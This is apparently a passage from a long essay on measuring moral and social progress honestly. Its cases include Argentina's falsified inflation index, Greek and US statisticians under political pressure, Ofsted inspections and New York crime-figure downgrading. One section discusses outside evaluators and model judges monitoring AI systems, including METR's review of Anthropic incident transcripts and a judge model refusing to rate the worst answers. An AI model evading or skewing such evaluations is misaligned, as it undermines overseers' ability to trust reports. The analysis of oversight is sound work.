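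The false index distorted other indicators too. INDEC used food prices to set its poverty lines, so understating inflation made poverty look lower. Using online prices, Cavallo estimated that 25.9% of the population was poor in early 2011, compared with an official 9.9%. On a dashboard of inflation, poverty and real wages, all three would have appeared to improve because of the same false index. The manipulation was visible in one official series, the GDP deflator, a broader measure of prices that few voters follow. It had moved closely with the consumer price index until 2006, then began rising much faster. Cavallo thinks the government allowed this because applying the lower inflation rate to GDP would have produced impossibly high growth.

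Outside data exposed the manipulation but did not end it. In 2011 the government sent economists letters imposing large fines and threatening jail if they kept publishing their own estimates, and most stopped. The government could not interfere with Cavallo's data, which he collected remotely. The International Monetary Fund reprimanded Argentina in 2013, but the official index continued until a new government suspended it in December 2015.

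Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2016) gave survey respondents in Argentina different inflation estimates and found that they corrected the official figures for the bias they suspected, rather than ignoring them or taking them at face value. But shoppers see prices every week, and they could learn roughly how large the bias was from private estimates. Hardly anyone could make a similar correction to a false figure for forced labour.

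*In Argentina, inflation data row kindles fears of political meddling* (Miller, 2026) reports that official inflation now roughly agrees with independent forecasts. But INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned in February 2026 after the government postponed a new method for calculating inflation. The existing method uses a 2004 survey of household spending, and market sources told Miller that the new one would probably have shown at least slightly higher inflation. The economy minister said the change would wait until inflation had fallen for good.

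A government can gain from an old method without falsifying any prices. Suppose rent and utilities rise by 4% in a month and everything else rises by 2%. Inflation is 2.4% if rent and utilities make up 20% of the basket, and 2.7% if they make up 35%. Both calculations are honest, so the safeguards have to be published methods and a statistician who can choose between them without the government's permission. Lavagna could not do this, but his resignation at least made the disagreement public.

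### Greece and Andreas Georgiou

Before its debt crisis, Greece reported deficits that its European partners did not trust. Under international pressure, it set up an independent statistical authority, ELSTAT, and in August 2010 appointed Andreas Georgiou, a statistics expert from the IMF, to run it. In November he sent Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, revised figures that put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP, as bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026) recounts.

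The EU accepted the figures, but many Greek politicians accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify austerity. Prosecutors charged him with complicity against the state, and the courts cleared him three times, most recently in 2019. Supreme Court prosecutors had acted to annul the first two acquittals, according to the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece's Georgiou* (2021).

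In a separate case, Georgiou was tried for sending the figures to Eurostat without asking ELSTAT's board to approve them. The European code of practice gives the head of a statistical office "sole responsibility" for such decisions, so holding a vote would arguably have breached the code. A court acquitted him in 2016, but an appeal court tried him again in 2017 and gave him a two-year suspended sentence, which the Supreme Court confirmed in 2018. *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025) describes these events. Xafa is a former IMF official and firmly on his side, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in 2023 that Greece had denied him a fair trial.

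The Greek government challenged that ruling and then withdrew its challenge, as Amstat News (2023) reported. The Supreme Court agreed in 2025 to reopen the case. In September 2026 it annulled the conviction, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026).

Georgiou also lost a civil case over a 2014 press release, in which he wrote that ELSTAT's figures had been repeatedly validated while earlier ones had often been questioned. The official responsible for the earlier figures sued him for "simple slander", which under Greek law can include true statements. In 2017 a court ordered Georgiou to pay €10,000 plus interest and to publish part of the judgment, according to Amstat News. An appeal court upheld this in 2021, but the Supreme Court annulled the appeal decision in 2023.

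Foreign validators protected the Greek deficit figure very well. Greek politicians could denounce it, but they couldn't replace it with a lower one that Eurostat would have to accept. The validators were much less able to protect the statistician, who spent most of fifteen years defending himself. Other chief statisticians will have noticed, so a government that can't change a published figure may still discourage the next official from publishing one. Rules on dismissal are therefore incomplete without some legal protection for former officials.

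### The Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and lowered its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, that day. He claimed the figures were rigged but offered no evidence. Such revisions are routine because many employers answer the survey late, although these were unusually large. American law gives the commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed", so the fixed term did little to protect McEntarfer.

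The dismissal doesn't seem to have changed the figures. Career staff compile the monthly estimates, and the commissioner sees them only once they are final. A career official, William Wiatrowski, took over as acting commissioner, and the next report was worse, showing 22,000 new jobs in August and a net loss of jobs in June. For commissioner, Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau and an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation. Many economists, including some conservatives, objected, and the White House withdrew the nomination. In January 2026 Trump picked Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau.

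The bureau's annual revision in February 2026 was a better test. Each year the bureau checks its survey against tax records that cover nearly all employers. This time the check lowered the estimated number of jobs in March 2025 by about 900,000. Together with other revisions, it reduced estimated job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Much of the 900,000 correction concerned months before Trump took office, so he had some reason to welcome it. But a government that controlled the figures would be unlikely to have published the lower estimate of growth for 2025.

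Staff resisted interference here, helped by procedures and by tax records that would have made a false estimate hard to sustain. This evidence is limited because the acting commissioner came from the same staff, and nobody has yet seen what would happen under a commissioner who wanted to change the methods. Argentina's government had to fire the people who did the calculations as well as their boss.

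The bureau was less able to withstand a lack of money. It did not carry out the October 2025 household survey during the government shutdown, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month.

### Accurate figures and misleading conduct

Even an independent office can't stop people from changing their conduct to improve a figure that the office then reports correctly. Argentina's government also tried this, by making agreements with supermarkets to hold down the prices of particular goods for a few weeks at a time. Cavallo found 597 such products at one chain. The prices really were lower in those weeks, so an honest statistician would have had to record them. When the controls ended, the supermarkets raised the prices faster, and over the whole period they rose at about the same rate as the prices of other goods.

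To separate the two problems, write the indicator as

$$M = G + F + B + e ,$$

where $F$ is error from false reporting, $B$ is the effect of conduct that moves the measure without moving the goal $G$, and $e$ is accidental error. Independence can bring $F$ close to zero, but it leaves $B$ alone. It may even increase $B$, because people attach larger rewards to figures they trust, and officials who can no longer falsify a figure have more reason to game it. Independent surveyors would faithfully record the answers of kiln workers whose employer had renamed their debts.

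An independent office can help with $B$ indirectly by adding audit questions or changing its questions when it suspects gaming. To do this, it needs control over its methods, which Lavagna lacked.

### Outside evaluators in AI laboratories

AI developers mostly measure their own systems. They choose the tests, run them and decide what to publish, and a good result helps them sell the product. A moral progress score published under these conditions would deserve about as much trust as a ministry's survey of its own performance.

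In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). In early October the commitments were less than a month old, too recent to have a track record.

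An agreement between Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, illustrates the access such work requires. It lets METR, which is investigating several security incidents, examine transcripts from outside the incident periods, and it lets employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. Anthropic says that while assembling material for METR, it found incident transcripts that its own scan had missed. This is decent evidence that the prospect of an outside check makes a developer look harder, even before the outside body reaches any conclusions.

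The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, calls for an external auditor as well as internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit reported that month. Illinois has passed an audit law, which is a sturdier basis than a pledge because it binds companies until the legislature changes it.

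An external evaluator is not necessarily independent, however. As with statistical offices, independence also depends on whether the developer can dismiss the evaluator after a bad result or quietly decline to renew the contract, who decides when the findings appear, and whether the evaluator may publish its methods. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer is in a similar position to a statistical office whose budget the minister sets each year. Having all developers contribute to a fund, from which a separate body pays evaluators, would weaken this dependence. Assigning evaluators by lot would also help, since developers could not choose a lenient one.

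For a moral indicator, the evaluator should do the measuring itself. It would choose the questions, test the version of the model that customers use, and announce a publication date before anyone knew the score. Reviewing the developer's own report is a much weaker safeguard, because the reviewer may never learn which tests the developer ran and left out.

An embedded evaluator needs access to unreleased models, private transcripts and staff, and each additional person with that access increases the risk of a leak. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the work on their own computers, but then they control what the evaluator sees. The amount of material also makes evaluators dependent on developers. Anthropic's broadest search for similar incidents covered 481 million transcripts, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. An outside team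 would also need a model's help to read that much, and it would be better to use one made by someone else.

Delay is probably the hardest drawback for a developer to accept. If a company releases a new model every three months and an evaluation takes eight weeks, the company must either hold each model back or let customers use it unchecked for about 60% of the time it is the newest version. One compromise is to release the model on schedule but publish no moral progress score until the evaluator has finished. The developer would lose little except some advertising.

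### Who could measure moral progress

A consumer price index has a reasonably settled meaning, so the main concern is whether its producer is honest. Moral indicators require more judgement, and even an honest measurer with no stake in the outcome can be biased.

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, is one of the better candidates for an independent measurer. It measures democracy by asking experts, usually at least five for each question about a country, to rate things such as how much the government censors the media. A statistical model then combines the ratings, adjusting for experts who are unreliable or stricter than others. The governments it rates cannot dismiss its staff, and it publishes its data and methods.

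The main dispute about V-Dem is over its experts' judgement. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at signs of democracy that leave less room for opinion, such as how often rulers lose elections, and found little evidence of the worldwide decline that expert ratings show. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic. Researchers at V-Dem replied that rulers can weaken democracy in ways that simple counts miss, and that they found little evidence of growing pessimism among their experts. The reply is reasonable, since a ruler who controls the press may not need to cancel elections. But if experts' standards did change together, asking more experts wouldn't remove the error.

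The Global Slavery Index has a different weakness. Walk Free, a campaigning organisation that the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest co-founded, has published it since 2013. The first edition estimated that 29.8 million people were in modern slavery, and the 2016 edition estimated 45.8 million. Most of the increase came from better data and changes in method, so it didn't mean that slavery had grown by half. Critics such as Anne Gallagher, a lawyer who specialises in human trafficking, objected that the early editions presented guesses as measurements. For many countries without surveys, Walk Free had extrapolated from countries it considered similar. It later used more surveys and worked with the UN's International Labour Organization on global estimates, which partly answered the criticism.

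Extrapolation is a particular problem for an indicator of progress. If a country's figure comes mostly from a statistical model, its government could free thousands of workers and barely change its score, or do nothing and see its score improve because conditions changed elsewhere. Walk Free is also a campaigning group, so although it is independent of governments, it has some reason to prefer a high estimate, just as a government has reason to prefer a low one. This doesn't mean that Walk Free exaggerates.

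It would make sense to divide the work of measuring forced labour. A national statistical office could run the household survey, because it has trained interviewers and a list of addresses. A university in another country could design the questions, keep the secret audit items and publish the results on a fixed date. People who have escaped forced labour should help write the questions, since they know which answers an employer would tell workers to give. The aid donor should stay out of the measurement, because it too would like to report that its money worked.

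A suitable body to measure the morals of an AI system is harder to find. Other developers have the expertise but compete with the company they would be judging, and governments may prefer a model that favors them. Universities have less of a stake, though many rely on AI companies for grants, computing power or jobs for their graduates. A panel drawn from several countries and moral traditions could choose the standard, and a separate technical body could run the tests. The technical body could then be checked for accuracy like a statistical office, while the panel would have to defend its choice of standard with moral arguments.

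## Having people judge when indicators disagree

An independent office can publish two accurate figures that seem to contradict each other. In the same year, a country might strengthen its laws against discrimination and receive more complaints of discrimination. Combining the two figures in a formula doesn't show why both rose, and without knowing why, nobody can tell whether the country has improved. Someone has to read the complaints, talk to the people who made them and check whether the courts apply the new law. This close study of individual cases is called a qualitative audit, and the reasoned decision about what the disagreement means is called adjudication.

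Supporters of adjudication think people should use numbers to decide what to investigate, and then reach the conclusion themselves. Human judgement is harder to game than a fixed rule. A ministry that knows the formula can look for the easiest way to satisfy it, but an investigator who visits a brick kiln may notice that the owner has renamed his workers' debts, even without a rule requiring her to check. Investigators can also be careless or prejudiced, or decide what they will find before they start, but a written procedure makes this less likely.

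### A procedure for adjudication

1. Before the figures arrive, the measuring body states how it expects the indicators to move together. For example, it might expect complaints to fall within three years if employers discriminate less. People who already know the results can usually think of a reason why they make sense.
2. It sets the size of divergence that triggers a review. The trigger should be automatic, so that a minister can't dismiss an awkward disagreement as too small to matter.
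3. Investigators gather case evidence. They should draw most cases at random, because the most shocking ones may be unusual.
4. Each member of a panel reads the evidence and writes a provisional finding alone. The panel then meets and publishes its decision, its reasons and any dissent.
5. The panel records what evidence would change its finding, and when it will look for that evidence.

The panel must also be free to conclude that it cannot tell whether there has been progress or regress. If it always has to choose one, it will sometimes have to guess.

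### When legal protection and complaints both rise

Suppose a country extends its discrimination law to cover more grounds, and recorded complaints rise from 2,000 to 3,000 over the next three years. As with recorded hate crimes, the rise may come from more discrimination or more reporting. Here it may also come from complaints that the old law did not cover, and different evidence would support each of these explanations.

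| Evidence | More discrimination | More reporting | Wider definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched job applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnicity | Larger gap in replies | No change | No change |
| Share of victims in a household survey who complained | No change | Rises | No change |
| Old and new complaints, sorted by the old definition | Rise remains | Rise remains | Rise disappears |

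All three explanations can be partly true. Suppose investigators sort a random sample of the recent complaints by the old definition and find that 20% would not have counted before. That leaves 2,400 complaints to compare with the original 2,000. If the survey shows that the share of victims who complained rose from 10% to 15%, the estimated number of incidents fell from

$$\frac{2{,}000}{0.10} = 20{,}000 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{2{,}400}{0.15} = 16{,}000 .$$

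This estimate is fragile, because if the later share was really 12%, there was no fall. People may also have started to describe treatment they would once have put up with as discrimination, so the survey should ask about events, such as whether a landlord refused to show them a flat.

The job applications are a check that doesn't depend on what victims say. Suppose the gap in replies fell from 9 percentage points to 8. With 2,000 applications from each group in each year, chance alone could easily move the gap by 3 points. The panel could reasonably find that wider definitions and more reporting explain the rise in complaints, that there is no sign discrimination increased, and that a fall is possible but unproven. It might add that it would reopen the case if the next experiment found a gap of 12 points or more.

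If the panel thinks the wider definition is itself moral progress, for example because protecting disabled workers corrected an old injustice, it should say so separately from its factual finding, so that readers who disagree can still use the finding.

### False alarms

Indicators also diverge by accident. Suppose a basket has twelve independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of triggering a needless review in any period. The chance of at least one false alarm is

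$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\% .$$

If the figures come out quarterly, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 91%. A body that compared every indicator with every other would watch 66 pairs and, at the same rate, get an average of 3.3 false alarms per period. This is another reason to choose a few expected relations in advance.

A stricter trigger reduces the work but misses more real problems. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% per period, each indicator's false-alarm rate has to be about 0.4%. If the noise is normally distributed, a real divergence of two standard deviations will trigger a review only about 20% of the time, instead of about half. Keeping a fairly sensitive trigger and starting each review with a brief check is probably better, because a panel that spends months on every false alarm may stop taking alarms seriously.

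### What school inspectors add to test scores

England has combined indicators with human judgement on a large scale. Since the early 1990s Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, has sent inspectors to state schools to watch lessons, examine pupils' work and interview staff, pupils and parents. The inspectors know a school's test results before they arrive. In the 2000s they summed up all this evidence in one grade, from Outstanding down to a failing grade.

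Hussain (2013), in *The School Inspector Calls*, tested whether these grades contained information that the test scores did not, by comparing them with a survey of 14-year-olds and their parents that the inspectors had not seen. Among schools with similar scores and intakes, pupils rated teachers' practices 0.21 standard deviations higher where the grade was two steps higher. Their ratings were only 0.15 higher where the school ranked 50 percentile points higher on tests. Parents' satisfaction was 0.17 higher for the better grade, and had no clear relationship with test scores once Hussain took the grades into account. These differences are modest, but the inspectors had evidently noticed something that the scores missed. They were also willing to depart from the scores, giving one of the top two grades to about a quarter of the schools in the bottom quarter on tests.

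It is harder to tell whether failing schools improved afterwards, because a school often fails after an unusually bad year and its results would probably recover anyway. Hussain therefore compared primary schools that failed between September and November, which had time to respond before that year's tests, with others that failed between mid-May and mid-July, after the tests. Pupils in the early group scored 0.12 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.07 to 0.09 higher in English, which is roughly a third to a half of a year's teaching.

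He then checked for gaming. Differences between the pupils who took the tests explained little of the gain, so schools had apparently not kept weak pupils away. The weakest quarter of pupils gained most (0.20 in maths, compared with 0.05 for the strongest quarter), whereas in Chicago pupils near the pass mark had gained and the weakest had not. Three years later, when the children sat tests at secondary school, they were still 0.05 ahead, about half the original gain. The primary schools presumably got little credit for those results, so they serve as a rough audit test. The drop may not reflect gaming, since gains from good teaching often fade too.

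Hussain (2015) suggests in *Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector*, the peer-reviewed version of his study, that the inspectors' oversight may explain why he found no gaming. The study is good evidence that inspection can reward real improvement, but it doesn't show the effect of failing an inspection rather than passing, because every school in the comparison failed.

### Whether two inspectors agree

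For *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017), Ofsted sent pairs of inspectors to primary schools already graded Good. Each inspector decided separately whether the school was still good or needed a fuller inspection. The two inspectors agreed in 22 of 24 schools.

Some of this agreement would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

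where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected if both people gave each answer as often as they did but at random. Here $p_o$ is 92% and $p_e$ about 51%, so $\kappa$ is about 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With only 24 schools, the 95% interval for the true rate of agreement runs from about 74% to 98%.

Of the 11 schools that had a fuller inspection, five turned out to be good or better, including both schools on which the inspectors had disagreed. Some mistakes in a brief check are therefore acceptable if it leads to a closer look.

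However, the sample covered only larger primary schools and senior inspectors, as the education magazine Tes pointed out. Schools Week's *Ofsted reform should focus on inspection reliability first* added that Ofsted had not repeated the exercise and that nobody had tested the reliability of the lowest grade, which has the worst consequences for a school.

Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims (2023), in *Are some school inspectors more lenient than others?*, found larger differences in ordinary inspections. Across 22,754 primary inspections, Ofsted's permanent inspectors gave one of the two lowest grades in 44% of the inspections they led, and freelance inspectors in 32%, according to the University of Southampton's *FAQs for Are some school inspectors more lenient than others?* (2023). The figures were 36.4% for female inspectors and 33.1% for male inspectors. Permanent inspectors tend to get the more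 difficult schools, which explains some of the gap between them and freelancers but probably not all of it. The researchers declined to call either difference bias, since inspectors may hold different professional opinions. That is fair, but a head teacher could still reasonably object to a grade that depended on which inspector led the inspection.

Ofsted could make inspectors agree more often by giving them a list of yes-or-no questions. Ofsted's *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019) argues that this would measure the quality of education less well, so an inspectorate has to balance consistency against validity. The argument also applies to moral indicators. Two inspectors will almost always agree on whether a factory displays a poster about workers' rights, but the poster is very weak evidence of how the factory treats its workers.

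### From one grade to a report card

In September 2024 the government abolished Ofsted's single headline grades. The education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, called them "low information for parents and high stakes for schools" in the announcement, *Single headline Ofsted grades scrapped in landmark school reform*. The change followed a campaign over the death of Ruth Perry, a head teacher. A coroner found that an Ofsted inspection had contributed to her death. In November 2025 Ofsted introduced report cards, a kind of dashboard that rates six core areas on a five-point scale.

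Reactions to the new Ofsted inspections have been mixed. In a survey Ofsted commissioned from IFF Research, 88% of respondents from schools, nurseries and colleges thought their inspection was respectful and 81% thought the report card was accurate. While 48% believed the benefits outweighed the harms and 31% believed the reverse, four in ten reported a negative effect on their own or their staff's mental wellbeing. *Heads 'overwhelmingly negative' about new Ofsted inspections* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) describes a separate survey of 100 head teachers with worse results, in which 64% did not think the new framework was an improvement. Because both surveys collected opinions, they can't establish whether the grades are right.

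Report cards have also shown less variety than ministers promised. Tes' *Revealed* (2026) reported that only 5% of schools had grades showing both strengths and weaknesses. This may be because good schools are good at most things, or because inspectors form one overall impression and repeat it in every area. If inspectors are repeating an overall impression, the report card contains little more information than the old grade did.

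The achievement grade has a different problem, which is that the inspectors' judgement depends partly on the indicator it should be checking. To reach the "expected standard", a school's results must be broadly in line with national averages. In *Ofsted admits 'relationship' between disadvantage and 'achievement' judgment*, Chantler-Hicks reported that 43% of schools with above-average eligibility for free school meals fell below this standard, compared with 16% of those with below-average eligibility. Ofsted replied that schools whose disadvantaged pupils do about as well as disadvantaged pupils nationally tend to meet the standard, and it planned to compare schools with similar ones. Chantler-Hicks (2026) reported in *What you need to know from Ofsted's annual report* that by December 2026 the government was working with Ofsted and unions on further changes.

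Requiring written reasons has not been enough to make the grades understandable. In *Our game of guess the grade was more baffling than we hoped*, Lyons, a former inspector, describes a report that praised a school's leadership throughout but gave it only the middle grade. Lyons could find nothing in the text to explain why. A panel should therefore say both what it found and what would have led it to a different finding.

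Inspection also takes a lot of labour. Scott, in *First report cards show Ofsted still requires improvement*, counts 277 full-time inspectors for more than 20,000 schools, each due an inspection every four years. That is about 18 schools a year per full-time inspector, not counting Ofsted's freelances. Chantler-Hicks reported in *Ofsted publishes first school report cards* that ten inspectors spent two days at one London secondary school and had to return a month later for more evidence.

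### Objections to relying on judges

The usual way to reduce inconsistency is to use several judges. If three people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. But independence is difficult to maintain. Schools Week's *Ofsted double inspection pilot thwarted after inspectors spoke frequently* describes an early trial in seven schools where some pairs of inspectors kept talking to each other, and two pairs each gave a single shared verdict. Panel members should therefore write down their findings before they meet.

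Judges may also become too friendly with the people they judge, or hope to work for them later. Many of Ofsted's freelance inspectors also hold jobs in education, which could make them more sympathetic or just better informed. Rotating judges helps, particularly if nobody knows in advance who the judge will be. VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022) describes a field experiment in China in which state employees who didn't know who would evaluate them did less to influence a particular evaluator, and their work improved significantly. But a new judge knows less about the place and may be easier to fool.

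An inspector's verdict can also become a target. *The impact of subjective school ratings on principal compensation and turnover* (Hussain, Scrutinio and Telhaj, 2026) found that Ofsted's ratings substantially affected head teachers' pay and their departures from state schools, and that worse ratings had much larger effects than better ones. Head teachers therefore have good reason to focus on preparing for inspections instead of on their pupils. Giving short notice and varying what inspectors look at limit this, but head teachers will still do some preparation for a judgement that can end their careers.

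The most troubling objection to having a panel judge moral indicators is that it will judge by the values of its own time. A Victorian panel might have seen a rise in wives' complaints about violent husbands as a decline in family life. Adding more Victorian judges would not have helped much. Including people affected by the conduct would have helped more, but a society that doesn't listen to those people is unlikely to put them on the panel.

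Publishing a dissent at least preserves the argument against a decision. When the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains in 1896, only Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, and civil rights lawyers later drew on his opinion. The Court did not reject segregation in public schools until 1954, so dissent is a very slow safeguard.

### People and models as judges of AI conduct

Reviewers of AI conduct agree most when asked a narrow question. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people judged whether a model's response broke a particular rule, and agreed 88.9% of the time ($\kappa = 0.76$). In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), which studies models instructed to pursue profit, two people sorted responses into several categories and agreed on 76% ($\kappa = 0.56$). Most of their disagreements seem to have been small, since a version of kappa that penalises near misses lightly was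 0.81.

Percent agreement and kappa can both mislead when misconduct is rare. Two reviewers who each flag 2% of responses, but never the same ones, agree 96% of the time without agreeing on a single violation. Kappa would reveal this, but it can also understate how well reviewers agree. *TenetBench* (2026), which tests models against professional codes of ethics, reports a kappa of zero on a scale where one label made up 98.2% of the answers, although even the pair that agreed least gave the same answer 94.9% of the time. A developer should publish both figures, along with the number of violations that reviewers agreed on.

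The main drawback of human review is the time it takes. *The Profit Alignment Problem* used people for 100 observations and model judges for all 3,600 trials of its main experiment. If two people had each spent five minutes on every trial, they would have needed 600 hours between them. At five minutes each, the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic would take one person over 400 years of full-time work. Model judges are therefore unavoidable at this scale, and they often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the model judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time.

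Model judges and people agree more on scores than on reasons. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found a correlation of 0.84 between a model judge's scores and the average scores of 50 people. But the judge identified only 63% of the desirable behaviours that most people had marked, and when the researchers sorted scores into pass, borderline and fail, the judge and the people agreed on only 70% of scenarios. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares verdicts with the reasons behind them and likewise finds that people and models rely on different moral grounds. Matching scores may be enough for ranking models but not for adjudication, because adjudication is meant to explain why indicators disagree.

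The choice of judge also matters. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one model judge agreed with human labels in 87.9% of cases and another in 78.3%, on a sample with extra borderline cases. The disagreements were almost all about whether an answer took a side, because when the human and the model both judged that it did, they almost always agreed on which one. A model that learned to hedge could therefore look more or less moral depending on which judge scored it.

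*UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, found that models were slightly worse at judging their own answers than at judging other models' answers. One judge model, Fanar, often refused to rate the worst answers. If a developer left refusals out of the total, the score would omit many of the most serious violations.

A reasonable compromise is for models from different developers to screen the transcripts, and for people to examine every refusal, every case where the models disagree, and a random sample of the transcripts the models cleared. If people reread 300 cleared transcripts and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the cleared transcripts contain a violation they would have recognised. If two people each spend five minutes on every transcript in the sample, this takes 50 hours in total. Violations that today's readers would not recognise as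 wrong could still be common.

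## How much crime figures still told once police careers depended on them

A panel can make sense of conflicting indicators only if the indicators still carry some information. People disagree about how much information remains under accountability use, when rewards or penalties depend on an indicator's value. Critics who take Campbell's law seriously expect the indicator to become nearly worthless. Supporters expect it to become less precise, but accept this if the pressure makes people do their jobs better. New York's crime figures are a good test, because police careers there have depended on them since 1994 and outsiders keep their own records of some of the same crimes.

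### How CompStat works

CompStat, short for "compare statistics", began under police commissioner William Bratton. *Crime Numbers Game* (Eterno and Silverman, 2012) describes how it combines computerised crime data and maps with meetings at which senior officers question precinct commanders about their figures. The weekly figures concentrate on seven major crimes: murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny (serious theft) and car theft. A commander whose crime figures rose could expect a humiliating interrogation in front of colleagues and might lose the command. Before CompStat, senior officers did not see crime data until six months after the crimes, according to the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank that defends the system.

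A commander can reduce these figures by preventing crime or by changing what officers write down. Retired officers described burglaries recorded as criminal trespass, thefts recorded as "lost property", and a robbery recorded as two misdemeanours, a larceny and an assault. Theft became a felony at $1,000, so valuing stolen goods below that amount could also remove a crime from the list. Other officers discouraged victims from reporting, for example by refusing to take a robbery report unless the victim came to the station.

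Such changes can harm victims as well as the statistics. *The Crime Numbers Game* (Allinson, 2012), a review of Eterno and Silverman's book, describes how a detective questioning a rape suspect learned that the man had committed six earlier rapes in apartments. Officers had recorded them as lesser crimes, mostly trespass. Those records would have made it much harder to notice that one man was attacking women repeatedly.

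### What retired officers reported

In 2008 two academics, Eli Silverman and John Eterno, a former New York police captain, surveyed retired officers to find out how common manipulation was. They sent questionnaires to 1,200 retirees of captain's rank or above, and 491 (41%) replied. Of the 309 who had served under CompStat, about half knew of changes to crime reports. Among those who answered a follow-up question, 78% considered at least some of the changes unethical.

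*Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) describes a larger survey that followed in 2012. The researchers e-mailed 4,069 retirees of all ranks and received 1,962 replies (48.2%). They asked whether respondents personally knew of reports changed to make the figures look better, and had them rate the pressure managers had applied on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Year of retirement | Respondents | Knew of manipulation | Pressure to downgrade major crimes | Pressure to report accurately |
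|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 (before CompStat) | 484 | 30.3% | 3.77 | 5.25 |
| 1994–2001 | 415 | 34.5% | 4.16 | 5.75 |
| 2002–2012 | 871 | 55.5% | 5.63 | 5.28 |

Accounts of the survey give different sample sizes. The three groups add up to 1,770 because the researchers left out 45 people who had retired before 1981 and 147 who gave no usable retirement year. Fuller's *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?* correctly describes the 871 as respondents who retired from 2002 onwards. Allinson describes them as the respondents who served under CompStat, but that group includes everyone who retired in 1994 or later, a total of 1,286 people. About 49% of those who answered the question knew of manipulation.

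Eterno and colleagues suggest that CompStat started well and deteriorated. By 2001 crime had already fallen by more than 60%, so commanders found it increasingly hard to achieve further declines honestly. The pressure ratings fit this account. In CompStat's early years managers pressed harder for both accuracy and lower crime, but later the demand for accuracy weakened while the pressure to downgrade crimes grew.

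The jump from 34.5% to 55.5% is weaker evidence of deterioration than it seems, because the last group had more time to witness manipulation. The survey's instructions limited people who retired in 1994 or later to describing what had happened since 1994. If retirements were spread evenly, the middle group was describing about 4 years on average and the last group about 13. A constant 7% chance per year of learning about a case would produce figures of 25% and 61%, a bigger jump than the actual one. Officers who retired before CompStat were describing whole careers, which makes the contrast with them stronger evidence than it seems, although some may have forgotten incidents from decades earlier.

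A survey of retirees also cannot measure how many reports officers changed. Many respondents may know about the same case, and some may have learned of it second-hand. The Manhattan Institute points out that nearly every retired *New York Times* editor would know of a reporter who invented quotations, because everyone there heard about Jayson Blair. Eterno and colleagues reply that their respondents worked in many commands over several decades, so they were unlikely to be describing the same events. That reduces the problem, but knowing of five altered reports is still little help in estimating how many were altered in a city with tens of thousands of crimes a year.

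The respondents may not be typical either. They had registered on a police website for retirees willing to help in emergencies, which might make them loyal to the department. Officers with a grievance might also have been more likely to respond. The survey is good evidence that many officers knew of manipulation, but not of how much it distorted the totals.

### Independent records of crime

The criminologist Franklin Zimring offers the best defence of the figures, having compared them with records that police commanders did not compile. Police recorded an 82% fall in homicides between 1990 and 2009. In *The City that Became Safe*, Zimring (2011) found that the annual figures from health departments, which count deaths separately, correlated with the police figures at 0.999.

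He also checked robbery, where police recorded an 84% fall in nonfatal cases and killings fell by even more. If officers had simply been hiding robberies, killings should have fallen much less, because it is difficult to record a robbery as lost property when the victim has been killed.

Car theft fell by 94% in police figures and by just over 90% in insurance claims. Both show the same long-term trend, but they differ enough to matter for yearly changes. For every 100 thefts in 1990, the police figures show 6 after 19 years, while the claims show almost 10. That is a difference of about 2.5% a year, enough to make a small annual rise look like a small fall. Changes in who had insurance may explain some of it.

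Eterno and Silverman dispute how independent these records are. They argue that the medical examiner is open to police influence, and that from 1999 police discouraged car theft claims by questioning victims at length and making them return to the scene. The car theft argument is reasonable, because a victim who gives up on a police report may also give up on the claim. But the city had over 2,200 murders in 1990 and fewer than 500 in 2009, so faking most of the decline would have required officials to misclassify more than a thousand deaths a year.

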